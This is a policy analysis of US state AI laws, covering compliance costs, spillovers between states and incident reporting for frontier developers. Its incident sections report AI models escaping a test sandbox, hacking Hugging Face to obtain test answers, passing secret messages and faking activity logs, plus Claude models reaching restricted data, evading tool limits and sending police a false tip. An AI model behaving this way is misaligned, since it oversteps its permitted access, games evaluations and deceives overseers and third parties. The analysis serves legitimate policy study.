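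Definitions are the hardest to sort. The R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, complains that states cannot agree on what counts as a "high-risk" system, a "consequential decision" or a "deployer". A company may not be able to tell which of two laws is stricter if one covers more companies and the other more decisions. It then has to check its products against both, so rules that look like a stack can cost as much as duplicates. StateScoop's *State chatbot laws could create regulatory patchwork, new report warns* covers a similar complaint from ITIF about laws on children's use of chatbots. A legislature can avoid much of this cost by copying another state's definitions, even when it wants a different duty.

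### Who can bear a fixed cost

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, meaning it doesn't shrink with the size of the company. To illustrate with invented figures, if ten states each had a rule that cost a company $200,000 a year, the total would be $2 million a year.

| Company's yearly revenue | One state's rule | Ten states' rules |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 4% | 40% |
| $50 million | 0.4% | 4% |
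| $500 million | 0.04% | 0.4% |

*America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (Fortune opinion, 2026) argues that state rules favour the giants they are supposed to restrain, because large companies can afford lawyers for every state and startups cannot. The calculation supports that argument for a rule that applies to every company. It supports the argument much less for the frontier laws, because their heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and at that size ten states' rules would take 0.4% of revenue.

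By the same calculation, uniformity is a weak remedy for the smallest companies. If Congress replaced the ten rules with one, the company with $5 million in revenue would still pay 4% of that revenue to comply. A revenue threshold that exempted the company would eliminate this cost. Concern for small businesses therefore supports thresholds at least as much as it supports preemption.

Legislatures can easily set a threshold too low because each one looks only at its own rule. In this example, keeping the total cost to 1% of revenue would require a threshold of $20 million if one state had a rule, $200 million if ten did, and $1 billion if all fifty did. The frontier laws' threshold of $500 million would keep the cost within 1% for up to 25 states.

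These figures assume that work done for one state can't be reused in another. If $150,000 of the $200,000 covered work that a company could reuse, complying in ten states would cost $650,000 instead of $2 million. The smallest company in the table would then pay 13% of its revenue, which could still ruin it, and the largest would pay 0.13%.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of who should be covered. A well-funded laboratory can train a powerful model before it sells anything, and a small vendor's hiring software can discriminate as badly as a large one's. Some privacy laws therefore count the people whose data a business handles. According to ITIF, Virginia's law applies to a business that handles the data of more than 100,000 consumers, or of 25,000 if it earns most of its revenue from selling data. California's law, as first enacted, covered businesses with more than $25 million in revenue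 and smaller ones that traded heavily in personal data.

Advocates sometimes overlook these thresholds. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argue that California's privacy rules will make local coffee shop owners hesitate to use AI to expand across state lines, but few coffee shops take in $25 million or trade in personal data on that scale.

### When one state sets the rule for everyone

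Stacking is cheap for companies, but it lets the strictest state decide for the rest. The political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect" in the 1990s, after the spread of California's limits on car emissions. If a company can't easily make a separate product for California and can't afford to lose its customers there, it follows California's rule everywhere. California's SB 942 may work this way. It requires large AI providers to put an invisible watermark in AI-generated output, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. A provider may find it simpler to mark everything than to work out where each user is.

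The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) objects that this produces national standards without any national decision. California has about 12% of the country's people and 14% of its economic output, and a company must accept its rules or give up that market. Other states can add to the pressure by adopting the same rules. ICLE counts 17 states and the District of Columbia that have adopted California's car standards, which together account for more than 40% of the US car market. R Street makes the same complaint about AI, which it calls a "Sacramento effect".

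A writer for the Cato Institute proposes a test that would stop states from closing off national markets, taking over subjects that need one national rule, or working against national projects, while leaving some room for experiments. Arizona, for example, once limited trains to 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars. A railway could hardly rebuild its trains at every state border, and the Supreme Court struck the limit down. A state rule on how developers train a model looks much like Arizona's limit, but a rule on how an employer uses the model in one city does not.

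The same groups often complain that state AI laws create a patchwork and that California is setting rules for the rest of the country, but these complaints are in tension. If companies follow California's rule everywhere, they have one rule, and the remaining objection is that Californians chose it. When companies instead follow a different rule in each state, there is a patchwork, but California isn't governing anyone else. Critics have to show which is happening for each requirement.

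In *Living Under Someone Else's Law*, Gerken and Dawson defend these spillovers. They accept that people dislike living under rules they had no vote on, but they think democracy also means governing with people who disagree. In their view, Americans increasingly live among the like-minded, and Congress avoids hard questions by leaving them to the states. A rule that crosses a state border makes the losing side look for a compromise. It also weakens obstruction in Congress, because a senator who blocks a national bill no longer preserves the status quo.

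The two sides differ most clearly on eggs. In 2010 California banned the sale of eggs from hens in cramped cages, wherever the farm was. ICLE says the state's egg rules raise prices across the country and supports the federal government's lawsuit against them. Gerken and Dawson point out that California's law started a national debate and that by 2012 Congress was considering a bill to apply its standard everywhere. Large egg producers had agreed to some limits with animal welfare groups, but the bill failed. The episode is better evidence for their claim that spillovers start negotiations than for any claim that spillovers finish them. State AI laws have likewise prompted repeated bargaining in Congress but, so far, no general statute.

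Gerken and Dawson also argue that spillovers make state experiments larger, so they yield more data sooner. They are right when the question is whether companies can comply with a rule at a reasonable cost, as California showed with cleaner cars in the 1970s, but wrong when it is whether the rule prevents harm, because a rule that reaches everyone leaves no comparison group.

Fu and Phillips-Robins concede that too many conflicting rules would hurt the economy, but they argue that Congress should act against an outlier state only when its rule is flawed in substance and has a real prospect of becoming the national standard. Vermont's 2014 law requiring labels on genetically modified food met both conditions. Experts broadly agreed that such food posed no additional risk, and about half the states had similar proposals pending. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed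 a weaker federal standard that displaced it. Colorado's AI statute drew reasonable criticism, but no other state copied it, so it did not meet the second condition.

The case for federal action also depends on how a state's rule affects people in other states. California's frontier law mostly requires developers to publish documents and report incidents, and a Texan loses little when a developer publishes its safety framework. A California rule on which questions a model may answer would justify federal action much more strongly, because it would change the product Texans use.

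### What uniformity costs

A single national rule spreads its mistakes everywhere and makes them harder to see. ICLE, which generally wants fewer differences among states, gives the example of certificate-of-need laws, which require a hospital or clinic to show a state board that the public needs a new facility before opening one. A 1974 federal law made states adopt them. Congress repealed the requirement in 1986 as evidence of failure mounted, but 35 states and the District of Columbia still have such laws, which ICLE links to higher prices and worse results for patients.

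Federal law can also lock in early assumptions about technology. Paul Schwartz warned that Congress would find a broad federal privacy statute nearly impossible to amend, a problem he called "ossification". Bellia, in *Federalization in Information Privacy Law*, answered that narrow statutes ossify too. A 1986 federal law on the privacy of electronic communications resisted change until after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A 1988 law protects the records of people who rent or buy "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials", and two decades later lawyers were still arguing over whether it covered YouTube. Bellia proposes building in ways for a law to develop, such as letting individuals sue so that courts keep interpreting it.

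The same danger exists for AI laws that define a frontier model by 10^26 computing operations, because developers may find ways to build equally dangerous models with less computation. Three states can each revise that number, and one may notice the problem first. If Congress wrote the number into a preemptive statute without letting an agency update it, the whole country would have to wait for Congress to change it.

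Uniform rules also override differences in what people want. The standard statement of this point is the decentralization theorem, which the economist Wallace Oates published in 1972. If a national government can supply a policy no more cheaply than the states can, and each state's policy affects only its own residents, then people are at least as well off when each state chooses the level its residents want as under any single level for all.

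Suppose the strictness of a rule is rated from 0 to 10, and each state's loss is the square of the distance between the rule it has and the rule it wants. If one state wants 2 and another wants 8, neither loses anything under its own rule. The best single rule is 5, which gives each state a loss of 3 × 3 = 9, or 18 in total. A uniform rule is worth having only if it saves more than 18 in some other way. If the states wanted 4 and 6, the total loss would be only 2, and a modest saving on paperwork could justify uniformity.

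Frontier models meet neither of Oates's conditions, since one model serves every state. Hiring rules come closer to meeting them, though national vendors still save money by selling the same tool in every state.

### The published estimates

Industry advocates have produced most of the published figures, and nearly all of these measure the cost of a strict rule, not the extra cost of rules that differ between states.

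The most widely repeated figure comes from the study of Colorado's 2024 law that Young and colleagues wrote for the Common Sense Institute. Business and community leaders founded the institute, a research group that calls itself a voice for free enterprise. The study projected that the law would cost Colorado about 40,000 jobs and nearly $7 billion in economic output in 2030. Young and colleagues assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1% in six industries, including finance, housing and health care, and used a commercial model of the regional economy to estimate the effects. They chose 1% partly because data were scarce and partly to show that even a small burden would have large effects. They therefore estimated what a 1% cost increase would do, without evidence that the law would cause one.

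Young and colleagues' separate estimate for AI developers depends heavily on its assumptions. A study of Europe's data protection law found that weekly venture capital deals fell by at least 17%. Applying that drop to venture capital in Colorado gave 328 fewer jobs in 2030, and applying a larger drop of 39.6% from the same European study gave 764. Young and colleagues then cut the whole technology sector's contribution to growth by about 40%, which gave 30,359, more than ninety times the first figure. The Colorado Sun column uses the largest figure, rounded to 30,000. Their study mostly leaves out effects on consumers, so its estimates don't include the benefit of any discrimination the law might have prevented.

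Crenshaw and Richards extended this work to the whole country for the Chamber of Commerce. They put the possible loss at 92,000 jobs if small businesses slow their investment in AI, and at up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030 if productivity falls by 1%. They describe the 1% fall as a projection by the Common Sense Institute, but in the Colorado study it is an assumption borrowed from a Florida think tank. The national figure is also based on Colorado's requirements being in force everywhere, so it estimates the cost of one strict uniform rule and can't show what companies would save by avoiding differing state rules.

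CCIA gives a still larger figure, claiming that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Of this, $39 billion comes from assuming that uniform rules would raise AI adoption among federal contractors by 20%. The other $561 billion is the tax revenue on a 1.5% increase in national output, which is the entire gain from AI by 2035 in one forecast. CCIA attributes all of that gain to preemption, as if AI would add nothing to growth while state laws remained. CFO Dive notes that CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

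ITIF's study of privacy law comes closest to measuring the cost of divergence. It estimated that fifty state privacy laws would cost $98 billion to $112 billion a year outside the states that passed them, with small businesses paying $20 billion to $23 billion of that. ITIF counted 15 kinds of privacy restriction that states passed from 2003 to 2021 and compared them with industry profits. Each additional restriction was associated with about 0.39% lower profits, with larger effects in industries that spend more on software. ITIF calculated the out-of-state cost by assuming that a state's laws affect outsiders in proportion to the state's share of certain national industries, rather than measuring it separately. The profit comparison adjusts for the year, the industry and the size of the state's economy, but not for other lasting differences between states.

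The forecast also assumed that 32 states would have privacy laws within five years, at three levels of strictness. In January 2026, Crenshaw (2026) counted 20, most of them based on Virginia's approach. ITIF's total includes costs that a federal privacy law would also impose, and it excludes the value of the privacy people gain.

Official estimates are lower, though not much more reliable. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025), a critic of heavy regulation at the American Enterprise Institute, examines one that California commissioned for rules under its privacy law. The state's economists assumed that a company would need 120 hours in the first year to assess privacy risks, which comes to $6,768 at $56.40 an hour. For rules on automated decisions, they assumed 240 to 360 hours of programming, or about $22,000 to $33,000, and they expected later years to cost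 15% to 30% as much. They based the hours for risk assessments on conversations with industry, and those for automated decisions partly on their own judgement.

Rinehart thinks these numbers are too low, since small companies often hire consultants at $148 an hour or more. To check them, Rinehart asked three language models to act as compliance officers. Two estimated that the first-year risk assessment would take 400 to 580 hours, and the third estimated 90 to 250. These estimates are also guesses, since no model had seen a company's records. In *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (2025), Rinehart used four language models to estimate that another California proposal would cost each company $2 million to $6 million over ten years. The low end works out to $200,000 a year, the same as the invented figure in the sum above.

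The closest thing to a cost estimate for frontier developers comes from the federal Commerce Department, which once proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies with very large models or computing clusters. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Trade groups said this was far too low, and one of the language models Rinehart used produced an estimate of 1,140 hours for the first year. At $148 an hour, 333 hours would cost about $49,000 and 1,140 hours about $169,000. Both are less than 0.04% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

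Estimates for the same bill can also differ depending on whom they count. *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (Cardinal News, 2025), by a member of the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, puts the cost of a Virginia bill on AI discrimination at $290 million for everyone affected. The National Law Review cites a figure of nearly $30 million for developers alone. ACT | The App Association (2025) quotes an EU-funded finding that compliance accounts for 17% of the cost of building a regulated AI system, but Europe's AI regulation applies in every member state, so the figure can't measure the cost of state rules that differ.

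Nobody has a good estimate of what divergence among state AI laws costs. A good one would use records of real work to compare what companies spend on several different rules with what they would spend on one equally strict rule. The frontier laws are an easy place to start. From January 2027, California, New York and Illinois could ask the few large developers how many hours the second, third and fourth copies of an incident report took.

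## Incident reporting

From January 1, 2027, frontier developers will have to report incidents to three states. Illinois is one of them because its General Assembly delayed the act's safety framework and audit requirements until 2028 but did not delay its reporting section.

The table compares the parts of the reporting duty in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the Illinois act.

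| Part | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Four kinds | The same four | The same four |
| Clock starts | On discovering the incident | On determining that it occurred, or on learning facts that support a reasonable belief | On learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable public authority | The same | The same |
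| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Public records requests | Reports exempt | Reports exempt | Reports exempt |
| First yearly summary | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

The duty to report incidents applies to every frontier developer, including those with less than $500 million in revenue. But two law firm summaries, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, mention penalties for failing to report only in connection with large frontier developers. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue therefore seems to face no fine in New York or Illinois if it fails to report.

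### When the clock starts and how long it runs

Suppose an engineer finds that a model in internal use has been altering the logs that its monitors read. By 9:00 on Monday, January 4, 2027, the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that this is a critical safety incident. Its reports to New York and to both Illinois offices are due by 9:00 on Thursday, January 7. If that Monday also counts as the day of discovery, its report to California is due by January 19. If the altered logs put someone's life in imminent danger, the company has until 9:00 on Tuesday, January 5, to tell the police or another authority that can respond.

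A company can meet every deadline by filing all its reports within the shortest one, 72 hours, but that limit is still a burden. It includes nights and weekends, so a company that comes to believe at 9:00 on a Friday that an incident has occurred must report it by 9:00 on Monday, and the people writing the report may also be the ones trying to contain the model.

The deadlines' starting points cause more trouble than their lengths. Illinois's clock can start before anyone at the developer has concluded that an incident occurred, since knowing the facts is enough. California's runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", and a company could argue that it discovers one only when its lawyers decide that the event fits the definition. On that reading, a decision on Friday, January 8 would move California's deadline to January 23. New York's text joins two starting points with "or" and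 doesn't specify which governs when they fall on different days. A cautious company will use the earlier one, but a company that prefers delay might claim 72 hours from its Friday decision.

Some delay between an incident and its discovery is unavoidable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during security tests. One of them happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. A reporting deadline counted from the incident would have passed months before anyone knew about it.

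The European Union's AI Act also applies to these companies. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025), which a developer can sign to show that it complies with the act, sets specific deadlines. A first report is due within 2 days after the developer learns that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

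Which government is strictest therefore depends on what happened. If a power grid were knocked out on that Monday morning, the EU's two-day deadline would come before New York's three-day one. For a death, the EU allows a week longer than New York. If a model broke into another company's servers, the EU's deadline would be Saturday, January 9, and the states might not require a report at all.

Lawmakers should start the reporting deadline at the same point in every state, using Illinois's wording. States learn nothing from having different starting points, which create work for lawyers and make the dates in the three states' files hard to compare. The length of the deadline can safely differ for a few years. States would learn more from that difference if California asked for a fuller account on day 15, so that developers did not simply send it an earlier report.

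### Which events count

The shared definition, which New York sets out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), requires actual harm for three of its four kinds of event: theft of or tampering with weights, loss of control, and a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. Developers therefore don't have to report the theft of even the country's most capable model's weights until somebody is hurt. The fourth kind, deception by the model, is reportable before any harm occurs, but only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside any test designed to provoke the deception.

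An incident in July 2026 tested the definition. On July 16 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. KQED reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models, one of them unreleased, had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks in an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped, and hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

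*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the definition to this case. Nobody had died or been injured and the monetary damage was small, so only the clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but on the facts then public, the models might also have just used every means available to solve the task. The exception for tests arguably did not apply, because the test was meant to elicit hacking skill in a closed environment, not a real attack on a bystander. The hardest condition was a materially increased catastrophic risk, because almost any gain in a model's ability raises that risk a little and this incident was far from mass casualties. Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

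At a hearing on August 10, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services agreed that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the news site Mission Local. Later that month METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published an investigation for which OpenAI had given them limited access. They found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

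Faked logs make the argument that there was deception much stronger than it was in July. The catastrophic risk condition might still not have been met, but the office took its position before the public knew one of the most relevant facts. Arnold and Llerena argue more generally that a law shouldn't require the information needed to judge an incident before anyone has to report, because reporting is supposed to produce that information.

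Anthropic's disclosure of October 9, 2026 is an easier case. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
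- It used services that shorten web addresses to get around limits in the tool it uses to open pages.

Federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description.

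State law almost certainly would not have required a report. Only California's law was in force, but the answer would be the same under New York's and Illinois's laws because they use the same definition. Nobody had stolen weights, and Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact, so the clauses that depend on injury or mass harm do not apply. The false tip misled the police, but the deception clause covers only deception of the developer. The shortened addresses come closest to qualifying, because they could count as a deceptive technique against a control if they hid a destination from a filter Anthropic had set. But that clause also requires materially increased catastrophic risk, and Anthropic considered these cases significantly less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. There is also some doubt about whether Haiku 4.5, a small model, passes the threshold of 10^26 operations.

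Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency anyway. Some state and local officials therefore heard about the incidents as website owners, not through reports required by a safety law.

The public record of California's first year is thin. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the state's working portal, where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. The law doesn't require a tally until January 1, 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the responsible Assembly committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. An absence of reports could mean that nothing reportable happened, that companies read the definition narrowly, or that they ignored the law, and the statute gives outsiders no way to tell which. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once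 fought* reports that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. Because the reporting duty missed the year's best-known incidents, the state has so far learned little from it beyond what companies chose to publish.

New York and Illinois copied the definition before anyone had tried it, and all three states now share its gap. Uniformity spread the mistake, as critics of single national rules would predict. California is the most likely to act first. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September, after the incidents, Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

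Arnold and Llerena suggest a wider trigger that would include model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, and unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. To keep the burden down, they would allow slower reports for most of these events, with a simple notice first where a full report would get in the way of containing the problem. They also want agencies to have some power to adjust the list, since events that surprise everyone now may become familiar. A slower track for minor events answers much of the argument for the narrow duty, which is that the Office of Emergency Services doesn't want to receive every security problem at an AI company.

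The existing categories of reportable event should be uniform across states, and any state should be free to add separate ones. If California widens its reporting trigger, it could leave its four existing categories unchanged and add a fifth, such as unauthorized access to an outside organisation's systems. If each report were marked with its category, officials could still compare the old categories across all three states. If California instead rewrote the existing clauses, the same word would mean different things in different states.

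### Counting rare events

Common definitions matter more for frontier models than for most subjects because serious incidents are so rare that officials can learn little from a change in their number. Requiring developers to report lesser failures too would help. If developers reported 20 of these in an average year, chance alone would bring the number down to 10 or fewer only about once in a hundred years, so a fall of that size would be evidence of a real change. Researchers could also look for patterns among the lesser failures, such as tests that connect to the internet by mistake, as happened in Anthropic's four earlier cases.

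Adding up the three states' totals would not give a reliable national count, because each large developer operates nationally and should report the same incident to all three. Suppose California rewrites its definition and counts six incidents in a year, while New York and Illinois keep the old wording and count one each. The yearly summaries must be anonymous, so readers can't tell whether New York's incident is among California's six or is the same as Illinois's. The national total could be six, seven or eight. Readers could identify the duplicates if every state office gave the same incident the same reference number.

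Even if California and New York define incidents the same way, they may not receive the same reports. New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act*. A company that trains and tests an unreleased model entirely in California might argue that New York's duty doesn't apply, and unreleased models were involved in the Hugging Face attack. New York would then receive fewer reports and look safer than California only because of the difference in what the laws cover.

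Incident counts also depend on how thoroughly a company searches. After its first search missed an incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The wider search found no further cases as bad as the original four. A developer that examined a thousandth as many transcripts would probably report fewer incidents and look safer. None of the three statutes requires a report to describe the search, although the count is hard to interpret without that description. Arnold and Llerena worry that if a duty to report arises only from a company's own risk assessment, and nothing sets a minimum for that assessment, the company gains by assessing less.

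The offices can also share reports only as their statutes allow. California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets officials send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Illinois has nearly the same list and plainly means its own agencies, so an Illinois official has no clear permission to send a report to California to check whether the incident is also on file there. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to cover other states. The federal government is the only recipient that all three laws allow, so a federal office could assemble the pooled file without any change to state law.

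State data breach laws show how much researchers can learn from reporting rules under better conditions. California's law, the first, took effect in 2003 and required companies to tell residents when someone had obtained their personal data. Other states followed at different times. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used the different start dates to estimate the laws' effect in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). Using identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they compared changes in states that had adopted a law with changes over the same years in states that had not. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

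This worked because identity theft is common and one federal agency recorded it the same way for every state. The laws also directly protected the residents of the states that passed them. The estimate is still uncertain. Companies that improved their security to satisfy California probably protected people elsewhere too, which would make the laws look less effective than they were. Victims who received a notice may also have become more likely to complain, which would hide part of any decline in identity theft.

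Most of what states learned about whether data breach laws worked came from adopting them at different times, which allowed comparisons between states with and without a law. By 2018 every state had one, so that comparison was no longer possible. The laws' wording still differs, however, and companies with customers nationwide have to check 50 statutes after a large breach.

Nobody can repeat this study for frontier incidents because the same models serve every state. Reporting these incidents is useful for the information in the reports, which informs officials in all states equally well if they can see it and understand the categories.

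The yearly summaries should share a format and release date, and the state offices should have express permission to share reports with each other. Under current law, California's first summary may cover 2026 alone, while Illinois has until 2029. In a single state's summary, with one incident on file and only a handful of large developers, officials may struggle to describe what happened without revealing whose model it was. Pooling several years or several kinds of event would let them say more.

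### What a report contains

Each state's reporting system must record the date, the reasons, the short statement and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer may amend its report later but doesn't have to, so a three-sentence report could be all the state receives.

Three sentences would not have explained the Hugging Face attack. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would have needed to know: how hard the isolated environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives OpenAI gave the models, how the models' safeguards differed from those on released versions, how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took, and whether there had been earlier warnings. The last question turned out to matter because, Pho reports, OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. Pho also reports that METR and Redwood agreed to look only at the 18 days from June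 26 to July 13 and to leave aside how well the company had responded.

New York is the best placed of the three to ask for more information. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets the state's new office consider additional reporting requirements, including information after a critical safety incident. The office could, for example, require answers to a fixed list of questions once the developer has contained the problem. Reporting in stages makes an early deadline much easier to defend because the first report can be brief. The EU code already works this way, with a short first report, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

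States would learn the most about incident reporting by differing on follow-up questions. If New York asked detailed questions and California did not, officials could compare two files on the same incident and see which answers had changed a decision. A few cases would be enough, since officials would not need to measure any effect on the number of incidents. Developers would have only modest extra work, because their staff investigate serious failures anyway and could reuse their New York answers for any other state that asked. The four common items should be the same everywhere, and New York should be free to add follow-up questions. After two or three years, the questions that proved useful could go onto everyone's form.

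Detailed reports carry more risk than short ones, because an account of how a model escaped may help someone else repeat it, and a description of how thieves reached model weights may reveal a vulnerability that is still open. All three states exempt the reports from public records requests. In California and Illinois, officials must also strongly consider risks to trade secrets, security and public safety before they pass a report on, while New York leaves that to the office's discretion. A state that asks for more detail needs better security, which a small new office may lack at first. New York would be sensible to inspect the most sensitive technical answers at the developer's premises instead of storing them.

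### Who should receive the reports

Across California, New York and Illinois, incident reports now go to two emergency management offices, a financial regulator and an attorney general. New York's choice of its Department of Financial Services makes some sense, since banks and insurers have had to notify it of serious cyber incidents within 72 hours since 2017. California's cybersecurity centre runs that state's reporting portal. Illinois sends each report both to an emergency agency, which might respond to the danger, and to the attorney general, who can sue the company.

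Reporting rules can multiply and differ when no one plans who should receive the reports, as happened with federal rules on cyber incidents. In *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government* (2023), the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements run by 22 agencies, and seven more that agencies had proposed. Each agency had a reason for its rule, but the rules used different definitions, deadlines and forms. The department recommended a model definition, a common form, and a model deadline of 72 hours after an organization reasonably believes a reportable incident has occurred.

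Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 to bring some order to incident reporting. It requires companies in critical sectors to report major incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. A company can skip that report if it gives another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar timetable and the two agencies have agreed to share it. None of this binds companies until CISA issues a final rule, so three and a half years after the law passed, it had not eliminated any duplicate reports. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for finalizing it, and moved its target to May 2026.

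That history weakens the argument that Congress should take over AI incident reporting to reduce the burden on companies. The three states use the same definition and nearly the same form, so their requirements are much more alike than those of the 22 federal agencies were. If a federal rule displaced the state duties and its details took years to write, nobody would have a right to the reports in the meantime.

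A better argument for a federal role is that states lack the means to act on some of what they learn. Arnold and Llerena point out that state agencies often don't have the resources, expertise or political legitimacy to handle national security threats, and that a report that stays in an office with little authority brings most of the burden of reporting and little of the benefit. If a model helped someone design a weapon, Illinois's emergency office would probably call the federal government. The federal government also has the intelligence needed to judge whether an attack on a developer came from a foreign state.

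Sending incident reports to several recipients is still useful, mainly because any one of them may do nothing. After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI with little success, while California's attorney general announced an investigation. After Anthropic's October disclosure, however, the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems. Neither the federal government nor the states can be relied on to respond every time, and their interest may change with an election.

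If three offices each had a 30 percent chance of overlooking a serious report, and their mistakes were independent, all three would overlook it less than 3 percent of the time. Their mistakes would not be fully independent, though, because they would read the same short statement, probably with the same shortage of specialists, and each might assume that another was handling it. A fourth office would therefore reduce the risk by less than this calculation suggests, and every extra copy adds a place from which the report might leak. The EU's AI Office could also be a useful reader. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows it to share information with other countries that sign confidentiality agreements.

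Several offices should therefore keep the right to receive reports, including at least one state office that can investigate and one federal office with technical staff, but developers should have to file only once. This arrangement already has a basis in New York law, whose clause on equivalent federal rules would still require a developer to send the state a copy of any federal report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) leaves California to decide how officials should sort incident information once it arrives. The offices can usefully differ on this, because an emergency manager and a financial regulator may notice different things in the same report.

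The states can create the single filing without Congress. Each statute requires its office to set up a reporting mechanism but leaves most of the design open. Before January 1, the three offices could agree on one web form that sends the same report, with the same reference number, to all four recipients.

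## Frontier safety frameworks and outside audits

Officials can learn from incident reports what went wrong at a developer, and from its safety framework what it had promised to do about such risks. The three state laws hold each large frontier developer to its own promises.

### What a developer must write, publish and follow

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a safety framework, implement it, comply with it and publish it on its website. New York and Illinois copied this wording. Besides capability thresholds and the security of model weights, the ten topics a framework must cover include how the developer uses outside testers, how it decides whether to release a model or use it heavily inside the company, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight.

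The statutes list the topics a framework must cover, but each company decides what to promise on them. A developer's framework might promise that outside experts will test any model that could help someone make a biological weapon before the company releases it. If the company then releases such a model after only in-house tests, it breaks the law, although no statute requires outside tests. If it had first revised the framework to promise only in-house tests, it would not have broken the law by skipping outside ones. It would only have had to publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification for the change. Developers must also review their frameworks at least once a year.

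The statutes also require a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must explain each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years.

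The third document is confidential. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. In California the developer can choose a different schedule itself, while in New York and Illinois the state office has to agree to it. This duty is important, since one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

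All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

### From a vetoed bill to three similar laws

California's first attempt, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024, went much further. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire an outside auditor every year. They also could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. A violation that caused harm could have cost a developer up to 10% of what it spent on computing power to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

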